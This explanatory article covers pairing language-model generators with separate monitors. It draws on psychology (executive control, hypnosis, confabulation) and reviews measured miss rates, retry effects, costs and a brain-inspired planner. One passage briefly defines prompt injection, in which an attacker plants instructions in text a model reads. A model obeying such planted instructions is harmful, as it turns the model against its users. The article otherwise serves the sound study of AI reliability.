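# Pairing a generative model with a separate monitor to make AI reliable

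## The proposal and its basis in psychology

A large language model is a computer program trained on a huge collection of documents to continue text. People use it to answer questions, write software, plan tasks and operate other programs. Its output is nearly always fluent and often right, but some of it is false, and the false parts read just like the true ones. One family of proposals addresses this by pairing the language model, called the *generator*, with a *monitor* that inspects its output and then accepts it, rejects it, returns it with comments or passes the task to a slower system or a person. Almost anything that can judge the output can serve as a monitor, including a program that runs tests, a search of a reference work, another language model, or the same model on a second pass.

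People have something comparable to a separate monitor. Psychologists call it *executive monitoring*, the supervision of automatic behaviour that detects conflict and error. A recent argument for pairing generators with monitors starts from what happens to people when that supervision weakens. The argument also depends on how a language model produces a sentence.

### How a language model produces text

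A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the whole calculation runs again on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more such rounds. The probability of a complete passage x₁ … xₙ is therefore a product of single steps:

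p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor measures how well a token fits what precedes it, not whether the sentence is true. Likely sentences are often true because much of the training text is accurate, but they are less reliable on subjects that the text barely covers. If someone asks for the birth year of a minor nineteenth-century botanist, the model may spread its probability over several dozen plausible years. The sampling step then picks one, and the resulting sentence is as grammatical and sounds as confident as a sentence about Darwin.

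De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, identify vague prompts and trick questions as other conditions, besides missing information, that produce such errors. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, both people and language models may answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Developers can make a model's output more predictable by lowering a setting called temperature, which at low values confines the output to high-probability tokens, but the most likely continuation can still be false.

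After training a model to predict text, developers reward answers that human raters prefer or that pass some check. *Reasoning models* learn to write out their working at length before they answer, which can help them catch some of their own mistakes. These methods make good answers more likely, but the model still generates text token by token, and a reader still cannot tell from a sentence's polish whether it is true.

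The usual word for these errors is "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and that a language model has no sensory experiences. They prefer *confabulation*, the psychiatric term for false memories that a person produces without intending to deceive. De Boer and colleagues agree for text, but keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition programs that transcribe words nobody spoke. They exclude cases where a model repeats a mistake from its training data, because such a model is only misinformed.

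Medical cases of confabulation also show that checking a statement can require outside information. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes a patient who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who needed admission to the neurology department, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that he had problems too and had sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing, because most confabulations are plausible and only a listener who knows the patient's circumstances can pick them out. The radiologist could have discovered the error by calling the ward, but not by listening more carefully. A monitor that has only the generator's text is in much the same position, unless it has some knowledge that the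 generator lacked.

### The argument from hypnosis

*Automatic Minds* (Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani, 2026) compares language models with people under hypnosis. It was released as a preprint in November 2025 and later published in *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani argue that both complete patterns while supervision is weak or unreliable, and that this one condition explains both their fluency and their characteristic mistakes.

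Riva and colleagues compare hypnotised people with language models under three principles. The first is automaticity, meaning that responses come from association, not deliberation. A hypnotised person's arm rises without their feeling that they willed it, and a model produces each token in a single pass of computation. The second is suppressed monitoring, under which they place the false memories that hypnotised people report with confidence and the fabrications of language models. The third is heightened dependence on context, where an immediate cue overrides stable knowledge. The cue is the therapist's suggestion for the hypnotised person and the prompt for the model. Their examples for models are elaborating on a false premise and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker redirects a model's behaviour by planting instructions in the text it reads.

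From this they conclude that AI will become reliable only when developers pair the fluent generator with a second mechanism that supervises it. They call such designs "hybrid architectures". For the near term they recommend content filters and human oversight, which would do for the model what a careful therapist does for the patient. For later systems they suggest external knowledge bases for checking facts, separately trained models that evaluate the output, and built-in consistency checks. In a popular article for 360info, Riva calls such internal supervisors "cognitive immune systems".

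These suggested monitors differ a good deal in what they could catch. A knowledge base brings in facts from outside the generator. A separately trained evaluator is another fallible model, useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from the generator's. A consistency check compares the generator's statements with one another, so it will pass any falsehood that the generator repeats consistently. Riva and colleagues do not rank these monitors, and the hypnosis comparison gives no grounds for doing so.

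### Two systems for the control of action

Their argument rests on a much older theory. In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) set out to explain how people carry out most of their actions without thinking about them and why they sometimes have to think. According to *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, Norman came to the problem because he wanted to explain slips of action, and Shallice because he wanted to understand what the frontal lobes do.

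In Norman and Shallice's model, a *schema* is a stored routine for a piece of behaviour. Braking and changing gear are schemas, and both belong to a larger schema for driving. Each active schema has an activation value, which rises when the larger schema switches on, when the surroundings match the schema's trigger conditions, or when the person is motivated. Schemas that need the same resources inhibit one another, and a schema takes control of action once its activation passes a threshold. Norman and Shallice called this competition *contention scheduling*. It runs without deliberate attention.

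A second mechanism, the *supervisory attentional system*, sits above this one. It monitors ongoing activity and can raise or lower the activation of schemas. This influences the competition between them, but the system cannot select an action directly, and when attention lapses the activation values drift back to where they were. Norman and Shallice list five kinds of task that need supervision: planning or making decisions, troubleshooting, novel or poorly learned sequences, dangerous or technically difficult actions, and resisting a strong habit or temptation. In other tasks, supervision does more harm than good because it is slow and forces actions that could run in parallel to run one at a time.

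Without supervision, habits override intentions. Norman and Shallice retell the case of a man who went to his garage to drive to work and found that he had stopped to put on his Wellington boots and gardening jacket. They call this a *capture error*, in which a frequent routine takes over from an intended one that shares features with it. Patients with frontal-lobe damage show a more severe failure in the Wisconsin card-sorting test, which requires them to sort cards by one property, such as colour, and then switch to another when the rule changes. They tend to keep sorting by the old property even when the examiner tells them that they are wrong.

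Riva and colleagues apply this model directly to AI. They describe a language model as contention scheduling without a supervisor, in which different parts of the input compete to influence the next token and the user's prompt acts as a temporary outside supervisor. Some engineers have built planners with modules named after the brain regions involved. An important difference is that Norman and Shallice's supervisor biases a choice while it is being made, whereas most AI monitors judge a finished proposal and can forbid it, a stronger power than the psychological model gives the supervisor. Returning a proposal with comments is closer to the original model, because the comments become part of the generator's input and shift the probabilities of its next attempt, but the generator still makes the selection.

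### Detecting an error and correcting it

If supervision takes effort and only some tasks need it, something has to signal when it is needed. *Conflict monitoring and cognitive control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) called the question of how the brain detects this need neglected, and proposed that the brain monitors for conflict between its own processes. The paper linked this monitoring to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that becomes more active when conflict occurs.

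The standard test is the Stroop task. A participant sees the word "red" in green letters and has to name the colour of the letters, but the habit of reading pushes them towards saying "red". Kerns and colleagues (2004), in *Anterior cingulate conflict monitoring and adjustments in control*, found that conflict-related activity in the anterior cingulate during this task predicts greater activity in the prefrontal cortex and a later adjustment in behaviour. So one region normally detects the conflict and others act on it.

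Hypnosis may break that link. Egner, Jamieson and Gruzelier (2005), in *Hypnosis decouples cognitive control from conflict monitoring processes of the frontal lobe*, scanned 22 people during a Stroop task, before and after a hypnotic induction that did not mention the task. Eleven were highly susceptible to hypnosis and eleven were hardly susceptible. In the susceptible group, conflict-related activity in the anterior cingulate rose under hypnosis. Activity in the left lateral frontal cortex, which the researchers took as a sign of control being applied, did not change in either group. Some weeks later, they recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes. On the trials with the most conflict, hypnosis was accompanied by less coordination of fast brain rhythms between the midline and the left side of the frontal lobes in susceptible participants, and more in the others. Egner and colleagues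 concluded that hypnosis uncouples detecting conflict from the control that normally follows.

This interpretation rests on brain signals more than on an observed failure. In the scanner, the hypnotised participants named colours as quickly and accurately as the others, perhaps because a new word appeared only about every ten seconds. The finding that control activity stayed flat comes from a small sample, and the researchers located their control region only after loosening the statistical threshold. Some support comes from a conference poster by Cleary, Jamieson and colleagues (2012), who found that under hypnosis the early electrical response to an error grew stronger in susceptible people while a later response was impaired.

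Other studies complicate the view that hypnosis weakens supervision. Riva and colleagues write that activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate falls under hypnosis, and mention as a paradox that it rises during some tasks. The evidence is more mixed than that. The systematic review *Functional Changes in Brain Activity Using Hypnosis* reports six imaging studies with increased activity in the right anterior cingulate and another with decreased activity in its dorsal part. The effect seems to depend largely on what the hypnotist suggests. Scientific American's *Scans Show How Hypnosis Affects Brain Activity* describes an experiment in which researchers told participants to see the coloured words as gibberish. The highly hypnotisable participants then did better on the Stroop task than the rest, with less cingulate activity. Because suggestion can improve accuracy, hypnosis can't simply be switching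 off the mind's supervisor.

The distinction between detecting and correcting an error does not depend on hypnosis, so these doubts do not undermine it. The card-sorting patients show it more plainly than any scan, because they received the information that they were wrong but did not change their behaviour. Detection and correction can also fail separately in an AI system. Blocking a bad answer requires only detection, but it leaves the user with no answer. Repairing the answer also requires the generator to produce a better one, and even a precise comment from the monitor does not help if the generator repeats the mistake or makes a new one. A model that reviews its own work without outside information has to do both steps alone.

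### How well the analogy holds

The proposal by Riva and colleagues depends on weak monitoring being the cause of confabulation, or at least a large part of the cause. Researchers who study confabulation in patients with brain damage dispute this. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) concentrates on patients who act on their false ideas. One was a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a ruptured aneurysm, who kept leaving her therapy sessions because she believed she had patients to see. Schnider and his colleagues compared such patients with others whose amnesia was just as severe but who did not confabulate, and found no difference in executive functions between the two groups. If weak monitoring were the explanation, the confabulating patients should have done worse.

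Schnider proposes a different fault, the loss of an early filter on what enters thought rather than of a late review of finished thoughts. In his test, participants look through a series of pictures and say which ones have already appeared in that series. They then repeat the task with the same pictures. Every picture is now familiar, so they have to sense whether it has appeared in *this* run or only in the previous one. Healthy people do this with little effort, as do amnesic patients who do not confabulate. Patients who confuse reality make many more false identifications on the second run. In healthy people, the brain's response to pictures seen only in the previous run differs from its response to the others after 200 to 300 milliseconds, before recognition sets in at around 400 to 600. Schnider infers that a part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, marks memories that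 do not belong to the present before the person knows what they contain.

Schnider himself reports some of the evidence on the other side. Executive functions can recover at the same time as confabulation stops, and executive dysfunction and confabulation tend to occur together in mixed groups of patients with brain damage. His theory also covers only one form of the disorder. Momentary confabulations, which patients produce in conversation or in reply to questions, are far more common, and only a small proportion of the patients who produce them fail his test. A chatbot that makes up a reference when somebody asks for one looks more like this common form, so his result weakens the analogy less than it first appears to. The result applies more directly to AI agents, which act on what they generate.

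Dalla Barba and La Corte reject both accounts. They write that executive dysfunction is neither necessary nor sufficient for confabulation, and they doubt that the brain could verify a memory such as last night's dinner in the 200 to 300 milliseconds that Schnider allows. They attribute confabulation instead to distorted information reaching a hippocampus that is still at least partly intact. They also make a more general objection, which they call the fallacy of the homunculus. Theories of monitoring place something in the frontal lobes that sorts true memories from false ones, as if it were a little person who already had the answers, but do not explain how it tells them apart.

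The most useful criticism in the literature for engineers may be that calling a component a "monitor" does not enable it to tell true statements from false ones. It needs a source of information to check against, such as a database or a test that the proposed program must pass, and it can be only as good as that source.

Riva and colleagues, who make the hypnosis comparison, write in one part of their paper that language models have no supervisory layer at all. In another part they accept that models show some self-monitoring, which is often implicit and badly *calibrated*, meaning that a model's confidence does not match how often it is right. The second claim is better supported. De Boer and colleagues also find rudimentary self-monitoring in recent models, though it is limited and depends heavily on the prompt. In his 360info article, Riva cites experiments by the AI company Anthropic,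 which found fragile and inconsistent self-monitoring in advanced models, as support for the comparison. Those results do fit the comparison, but a finding of no self-monitoring would fit it too, so the comparison predicts rather little about any particular model.

Riva and colleagues also state that the parallels are "functional, not literal". The brain and the model process information in a similar way, but they differ in their material, in how they learn, and in that a hypnotised person has experiences. De Boer and colleagues see a more limited likeness, mainly in observable behaviour. Both systems fill gaps with something coherent, but through fundamentally different mechanisms. De Boer and colleagues also suggest combining a generating unit with a controlling one, so the recommendation does not depend on the comparison with hypnosis. Similar behaviour does not show that a remedy for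 one system will work on the other, so the remedy has to be tested on the model itself.

*Automatic Minds* reviews published findings from two fields. Riva and colleagues did not build a monitor or test an AI system. Their engineering claim may well be right, but the evidence for it has to come from counting how many wrong proposals a monitor accepts and how many correct ones it rejects in actual systems, and the paper contains no such counts.

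## How a monitor changes the error rate

A monitor's *miss rate* is the share of wrong proposals that it accepts, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of correct proposals that it rejects. Together with the generator's accuracy, these rates determine how likely an accepted answer is to be correct. The system's final output also depends on what it does with rejected proposals.

### The loop and its four couplings

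The loop starts when the generator receives a task and writes a proposal. The monitor reads the proposal, usually along with the task and sometimes with outside information such as test results, and produces a verdict or a score. A rule, or coupling, then turns that output into an action. Common couplings are block, choose, return with comments, and escalate. If the action is another attempt, the loop repeats until the monitor accepts a proposal or the budget runs out. When the budget runs out, some systems return the last attempt and others return nothing.

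A system that *blocks* withholds whatever the monitor rejects. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, using 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark over three runs. One language model rewrote each answer as a series of justified steps, others judged the steps, and the system certified the answer or declined. The generator's first answers were correct 56.3% of the time and the certified answers 87.6%, but the system certified an answer in only 35% of attempts. Users would therefore have received a correct answer in about 31% of attempts, a wrong one in about 4%, and no answer in the other 65%.

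A system that *chooses* has the generator write several candidates and submits the one the monitor selects. It succeeds only if at least one candidate is correct and the monitor selects a correct one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that selecting a correct answer can be much harder than generating one. A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems and produced at least one correct answer to 98% of them. Majority voting, which submits the most frequent answer, was right on only about 43%.

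The monitor can also *return* a proposal with comments. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four chances to repair programs that had failed their tests, showing them the error message each time. Success rose by 5 to 17 percentage points on one set of programming problems and by 16 to 30 on another, with most of the gain in the first two repairs. The models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, but only about 45% of errors where the program ran but gave the wrong result. This difference makes sense because the message for an undefined name identifies the fault, while the message for a wrong result shows only that there is one. Revision can also make a correct answer wrong, which matters most when a model critiques itself.

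Finally, a system can *escalate*, passing doubtful cases to a stronger model or a person. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, built such cascades from eight language models. Two-model cascades beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points on average, depending on the benchmark and on the score that triggered escalation. Allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points. One reason is that questions that are hard for a cheap model are often hard for an expensive one too, so escalating them adds cost but often still produces a wrong answer.

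### The accuracy of accepted answers

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Its monitor accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so it lets through 630 of the 700 correct answers and 60 of the 300 wrong ones. That makes 690 accepted answers, or 69% of the total, and 630 of them, or 91.3%, are correct. If p is the generator's accuracy, a the share of correct answers that the monitor accepts and m its miss rate, then:

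accuracy of accepted answers = pa / (pa + (1 − p)m)

The false alarm rate is 1 − a. If the same monitor checks answers to a much harder set of questions, where the generator is right only 1% of the time, then 10 of every 1,000 answers are correct and the monitor accepts 9 of them. It also accepts 198 of the 990 wrong ones, so only 4.3% of the accepted answers are correct. The monitor is no worse than before, but there are far more wrong answers for it to miss. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) works through a case with the same 1% of correct proposals and the same 90% acceptance of correct ones, but a miss rate of only 1%. Even then, only 47.6% of the accepted proposals are correct.

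The formula is easier to use with odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one. Acceptance multiplies the odds by a/m, which is 4.5 for the monitor above. It turns odds of 7 to 3 into 31.5 to 3, and odds of 1 to 99 into 4.5 to 99. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2026) derives an equivalent rule for repeated checks. When a proposal has to pass several checks, each one multiplies the odds again if the checks err independently, but two monitors often miss the same errors.

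A monitor improves accuracy only if a is larger than m, and some monitors don't meet this condition. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), one language model defended its answers to 513 very hard exam questions while another challenged them. With one pair of models, only 25.0% of the true initial answers survived unchanged, compared with 32.1% of the false ones. The difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to trust the answers that survived. Another pair kept 73.5% of the true answers and 36.9% of the false ones.

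Designers can often lower a monitor's miss rate by accepting more false alarms. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compares two ways of checking whether an AI agent has completed a task on the web. A checking program that a language model had written in advance accepted 3.5% of failed results and 77.8% of valid ones. When the model judged each result directly, it accepted 31.7% of failed results and 98.6% of valid ones. At these rates, if a generator is right 70% of the time, 98% of the answers accepted by the checking program would be correct, compared with 88% under direct judgment. But the checking program would deliver correct answers for only 54% of tasks, compared with 69% under direct judgment.

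A monitor's miss rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, depends on the generator. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 language models check one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of the wrong mathematical solutions from a weak generator and 83% of those from a strong one. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong models tend to follow an early mistake to a coherent conclusion. At a miss rate of 83%, a monitor can multiply the odds that an accepted answer is correct by at most 1.2, even if it never raises a false alarm. An engineer who upgrades the generator therefore has to measure the monitor's miss rate again.

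### Retrying until something passes

A rejected answer invites another attempt. Return to the first example, where p is 0.70 for every question, and let the generator start afresh after each rejection. The system answers 69% of questions after one attempt, 90% after two and 97% after three. Its accepted answers are still 91.3% correct, because each new attempt faces the same three probabilities as the last. Iyengar gives the general result. If s = pa + (1 − p)m is the chance that the monitor accepts any one attempt, the chance of having accepted a correct answer within N attempts is:

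(pa / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the first is a ceiling that no number of retries can break.

In practice, questions differ in difficulty, so retrying makes accepted answers less accurate. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the generator has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 5% chance for each hard one, with the same monitor as before. Most easy questions get an accepted answer on the first try, so the questions retried are mainly hard. An accepted answer to a hard question is over four times as likely to be wrong as right.

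| Attempts allowed | Questions answered | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 43% | 11% | 80% |
| 2 | 69% | 51% | 18% | 74% |
| 3 | 77% | 54% | 24% | 70% |
| No limit | 100% | 58% | 42% | 58% |

Compared with a single attempt, unlimited retrying adds about 16 correct answers per hundred questions and 31 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the best limit in this example is two attempts. If it does four times as much harm, the good from a single attempt barely offsets the harm, and at eight times it would be better not to answer.

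*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in real programs. It tested whether weak models could match strong ones by retrying until their programs passed a set of tests, as many researchers then hoped. The original tests of two programming benchmarks served as the monitor, and much larger sets of tests determined which programs were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Among programs that passed, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited retries. When a wrong program was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number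 of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computation was free.

A strong generator's accepted programs can be correct more often than a weak one's, even though monitors miss a larger share of its errors, because it writes far fewer wrong programs. Iyengar found that the original tests on one of the same benchmarks passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and every correct program passed, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be correct and 97% of the strong one's.

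Newer measurements show how much differences in difficulty matter. On the mathematics problems above, Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. With the measured success rates, that figure falls to 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

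A retry also happens only if the monitor rejects an answer. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, Rykhtik (2026) gave two small models 72 programming tasks each, with one retry for any answer that failed a few public checks. Hidden tests then graded the answers. The checks never rejected a correct program, but 25 of the 69 programs they accepted from one model were wrong, as were 11 of the 62 from the other. Even a perfect retry would have raised the models' success only to 76.4% and 87.5%, because on the remaining tasks the checks had already accepted a wrong answer. This was partly because 16 of the 40 Python tasks came with no examples to run, so the checks could establish little more than that the code loaded. Arimbur's gains from repair also need some caution because, as Rykhtik notes, Arimbur describes no separate final test in the main procedure,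 so a wrong program that passed the tests would have counted as a success.

Neither starting again nor repairing the rejected answer is clearly better. One of Rykhtik's models solved 37 tasks at first, 43 with a fresh attempt and 38 with a repair, and the other solved 40, 45 and 46. None of these differences was statistically significant. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, found that most models lose 60 to 80% of their ability to fix a program within two or three attempts. They recommend then clearing the conversation and restarting from the original problem, so that the model stops working on a failed approach.

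### When checking is easier than generating

Adding a monitor is most promising when judging an answer is easier than producing one. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the *generation-verification gap*. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational, factual and aesthetic gaps, which have different causes.

The gap between finding a solution and checking one is clearest in computational problems. For example, the logical formula (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C) is satisfied when A and C are true and B is false, which can be checked by confirming that each bracket contains something true. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments, but checking any one of them still takes a single pass through the formula. Graph colouring, which researchers have also used to test language models, works in the same way. Each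 point must be given one of, say, three colours so that no two connected points match, and a checker only has to compare the two ends of every connection. No known method solves every large problem of either type quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A correctly written checker for such a task never accepts a wrong solution, so its miss rate is zero and retrying doesn't reduce accuracy. This advantage applies only to proposed solutions, because if a generator reports that no valid colouring exists, there is generally no known quick way to confirm it.

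For facts, the gap arises because recognition is easier than recall. When Davidson and colleagues trained open models on invented facts, the models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce it. Deployed models show a similar gap for facts that appear rarely in their training data. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. When it was shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Those rates make it a useful monitor, with a/m of nearly 7, but the researchers had made the wrong scores by altering the correct ones. The model may be worse at rejecting wrong scores that it produced itself.

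Models can also accept outdated answers as correct. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on an updated version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. Deployed models made a related mistake with music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. Longer reasoning did not close the factual gap.

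The advantage shrinks when the checker has to solve the problem itself. Zhou and colleagues noticed that language models often check a solution by working out their own and comparing the two. On hard problems the models' own solutions were often wrong, and such errors appeared in 39.1% of the cases where the models rejected a correct answer. Open-ended claims are even harder to check. Someone judging whether an essay gives a fair account of the causes of a war has no list of conditions to go through. They need much of the knowledge that writing the essay required, and another competent judge may disagree. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can measure a and m.

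Gupta and colleagues studied science answers, which fall in between because the final answer is known but the argument for it is in prose. They asked other language models to judge the certified arguments without seeing the answer key. One judge rejected the argument in 25 of the 105 cases where the final answer was correct. No person checked the arguments, so some of those rejections may be mistakes. Two pairs of open-weight judges agreed with each other barely more often than chance.

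### The price of checking

Checking uses computation that could instead generate more answers. The certifying system that Gupta and colleagues tested wrote about 8.5 times as much text per question as a single attempt by the generator. With the same amount of text, the generator could make eight attempts and answer only when enough of them agreed. Both methods answered 35% of questions, and 82.9% of the answers chosen by voting were correct, compared with 87.6% for the certifying system. With only 100 questions, that difference is too small to show which is better. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) reports that, for a small model on mathematics, a trained language-model monitor needed eight times the computation to match majority voting and 128 times to beat it by 3.8%.

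Checking can take less computation than this. The monitor in *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) scores two answers, and the system generates more only if the monitor rejects both. On a set of competition problems, this system reached 77% accuracy with three quarters of the text that majority voting used. Tests that run as ordinary programs can take almost no computation compared with a call to a language model. But even a short verdict from a model may take nearly as much computation as an answer. Zhao and colleagues found that a yes-or-no check by GPT-6 Astra, a leading current model, used 0.874 times as many tokens as solving the step it was checking. At that ratio, the monitor in the first example would use about as many tokens as 2.7 solving calls for every answer it accepted, counting the rejected attempts.

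On long tasks, designers can save money by checking less often. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps, with about a 5% chance of error at each step. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains came out right. In a separate set of 100, a program checked the result after every fourth step and sent the model back to the last good point if it found an error. Of these, 99 came out right, using the equivalent of about 25 solving calls instead of 16, with each check counted as if a language model had made it. Checking after every step would have raised that total, while checking only at the end would have meant repeating the whole chain after any mistake. The checker was exact, so the experiment shows what good spacing can achieve but not how well it would work with a fallible monitor.

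A monitor also adds delay. If it judges finished proposals, it can't start until the generator has stopped, and each repair has to wait for the previous verdict. Norman and Shallice made a similar complaint about human supervision. The generator can produce independent candidates at the same time, so choosing among them takes less time than repairing one repeatedly, although it may use more computation. Stopping at the first accepted answer saves some of that computation, and in Iyengar's simulations on competition programming problems, it cut spending by 5 to 25% with about the same success rate.

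False alarms discard correct answers, and extra attempts do not always recover them. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines checking programs written by language models and finds that 88 to 96% of their false alarms came from programs that rejected every result on their task, right or wrong. Retrying against such a program only adds expense. Where a person takes over after a rejection, false alarms take up that person's time instead. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) compares the cost of a human review with the cost of letting an error through in content moderation. If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, and the reviewer is reliable, review is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 5%.

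Blocking is most wasteful when the generator has only one attempt. Iyengar reports that an AI agent fixed 32.5% of a set of real software faults on its first try. Adding a language-model monitor cut that to 25.1%, because the monitor rejected correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planning method uses a small labelled trial to pick the most successful setting. This was no monitor for one attempt, a lenient monitor for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

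## Systems modelled on human executive control

Before Riva and colleagues argued for separate monitors, other researchers had already built and tested some based on psychological theories of control. The *Modular Agentic Planner* gives copies of one language model separate jobs that resemble the functions of areas in the frontal lobes. *SOFAI-LM*, based on the theory of fast and slow thinking, puts a fast language model under a supervisor that can invoke a slower one. Both outperformed unaided language models, but the planner's monitor had only the written rules of each task, while SOFAI-LM's had an exact test of every answer.

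### Six jobs for one model

*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) addresses a failure seen in earlier work. When language models had to find a route through a building described in text, they often proposed walking between rooms that were not connected, even though they could tell that such a step was impossible when asked about it separately. The researchers therefore moved this check into a separate model call.

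*A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) describes a planner with six modules. Each module is a separate call to GPT-4 with its own instructions and at most three worked examples, and none needs extra training.

| Module | Job | Brain region with a similar role |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets an intermediate goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
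| Actor | Proposes two possible next moves | None given |
| Monitor | Judges whether each move obeys the rules and explains any violation | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Writes out the situation after a move | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many moves remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Orchestrator | Decides whether the plan has reached the current goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

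An earlier version, *A Prefrontal Cortex-inspired Architecture for Planning in Large Language Models*, made the comparison with the brain in its title. The later preprint also relates most of the modules to standard parts of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, but the Monitor has no obvious counterpart there. Mondal and colleagues write that the planner needed the Monitor because language models invent moves and break rules, a reason that does not depend on neuroscience.

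One of the test puzzles shows how the modules work together. It is the Tower of Hanoi, disguised so that GPT-4 could not rely on descriptions of the puzzle in its training data. Numbers in three lists replace the disks on three pegs. Only the last number in a list can move, and it can join another list only if it is larger than every number already there. The goal is to get 0, 1 and 2 into list C in that order.

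Suppose list A holds 0 and 1, list B holds 2, and list C is empty. The TaskDecomposer sets the subgoal of having 1 and 2 in list B, which would free 0 to move to C. If the Actor proposes moving 0 to C immediately, the Monitor rejects the move because 1 comes after 0 in the list, and the Actor receives that explanation before it tries again. It might then propose moving 2 or 1 to C. Both moves are legal, so the Monitor accepts them.

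The planner chooses between the accepted moves by tree search. The Predictor writes out the lists that each move would produce, and the Actor and Monitor find two further moves from each position. The Evaluator then estimates how far each of the four resulting positions is from the subgoal, and the planner makes the first move on the path to the position estimated to be closest. Here it should move 2 to C, which leaves two moves to the subgoal, because moving 1 to C would leave three.

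The Monitor can't always block a bad move, because its exchange with the Actor ends after ten rounds. If it has accepted nothing by then, the system uses the Actor's latest proposals.

### Results with GPT-4

Mondal and colleagues compared the planner with several other ways of using GPT-4, including *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning within a single answer. The table gives the percentage of problems each method solved.

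| Task | Chain-of-thought | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the larger of two rewards | 91 | 100 |
| The same, after one connection changes | 69 | 85 |
| The same, after the rewards change | 54 | 48 |
| Four-step route between two rooms | 47 | 95 |
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 42 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 5 | 24 |
| Logistics | 17 | 24 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10.6 | 27.4 |
| StrategyQA | 84.7 | 87.7 |

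Logistics problems involve delivering goods by truck and aeroplane. Mystery Blocksworld gives arbitrary names to the objects and actions of a planning puzzle, so a model cannot rely on familiar words. StrategyQA asks questions that require several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop.

Some of these differences are small. The three reward tasks had 13 problems each, so the gap between 91% and 100% is about one problem. The planner's advantage on StrategyQA is three questions out of 100.

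The Mystery Blocksworld result is more informative about the Monitor, because the researchers ran this test without the TaskDecomposer and, to save money, without tree search. The gain therefore probably came mostly from proposing one move at a time and checking it. The worked examples in the prompts also mattered a good deal. Without any, the planner solved 8.2% of the problems, compared with 0.2% for GPT-4 alone. Even with them, it failed on nearly three quarters.

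### What the Monitor adds

To measure each part's contribution, Mondal and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and reran the three-disk problems. The full planner had solved 74% of them, compared with 50% without the TaskDecomposer, 32% without tree search and 27% without the Monitor. Removing the Monitor also raised the share of illegal moves from 0% to 31%, while removing either of the other two left it at zero.

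Mondal and colleagues call the Monitor the most important component. Its lead over tree search in problems solved is five percentage points, or about one of the 24 test problems, which is too small to rank the two. The Monitor's effect on illegal moves is much clearer, and it explains most of the drop in problems solved without the Monitor, because any plan with an illegal move counted as a failure.

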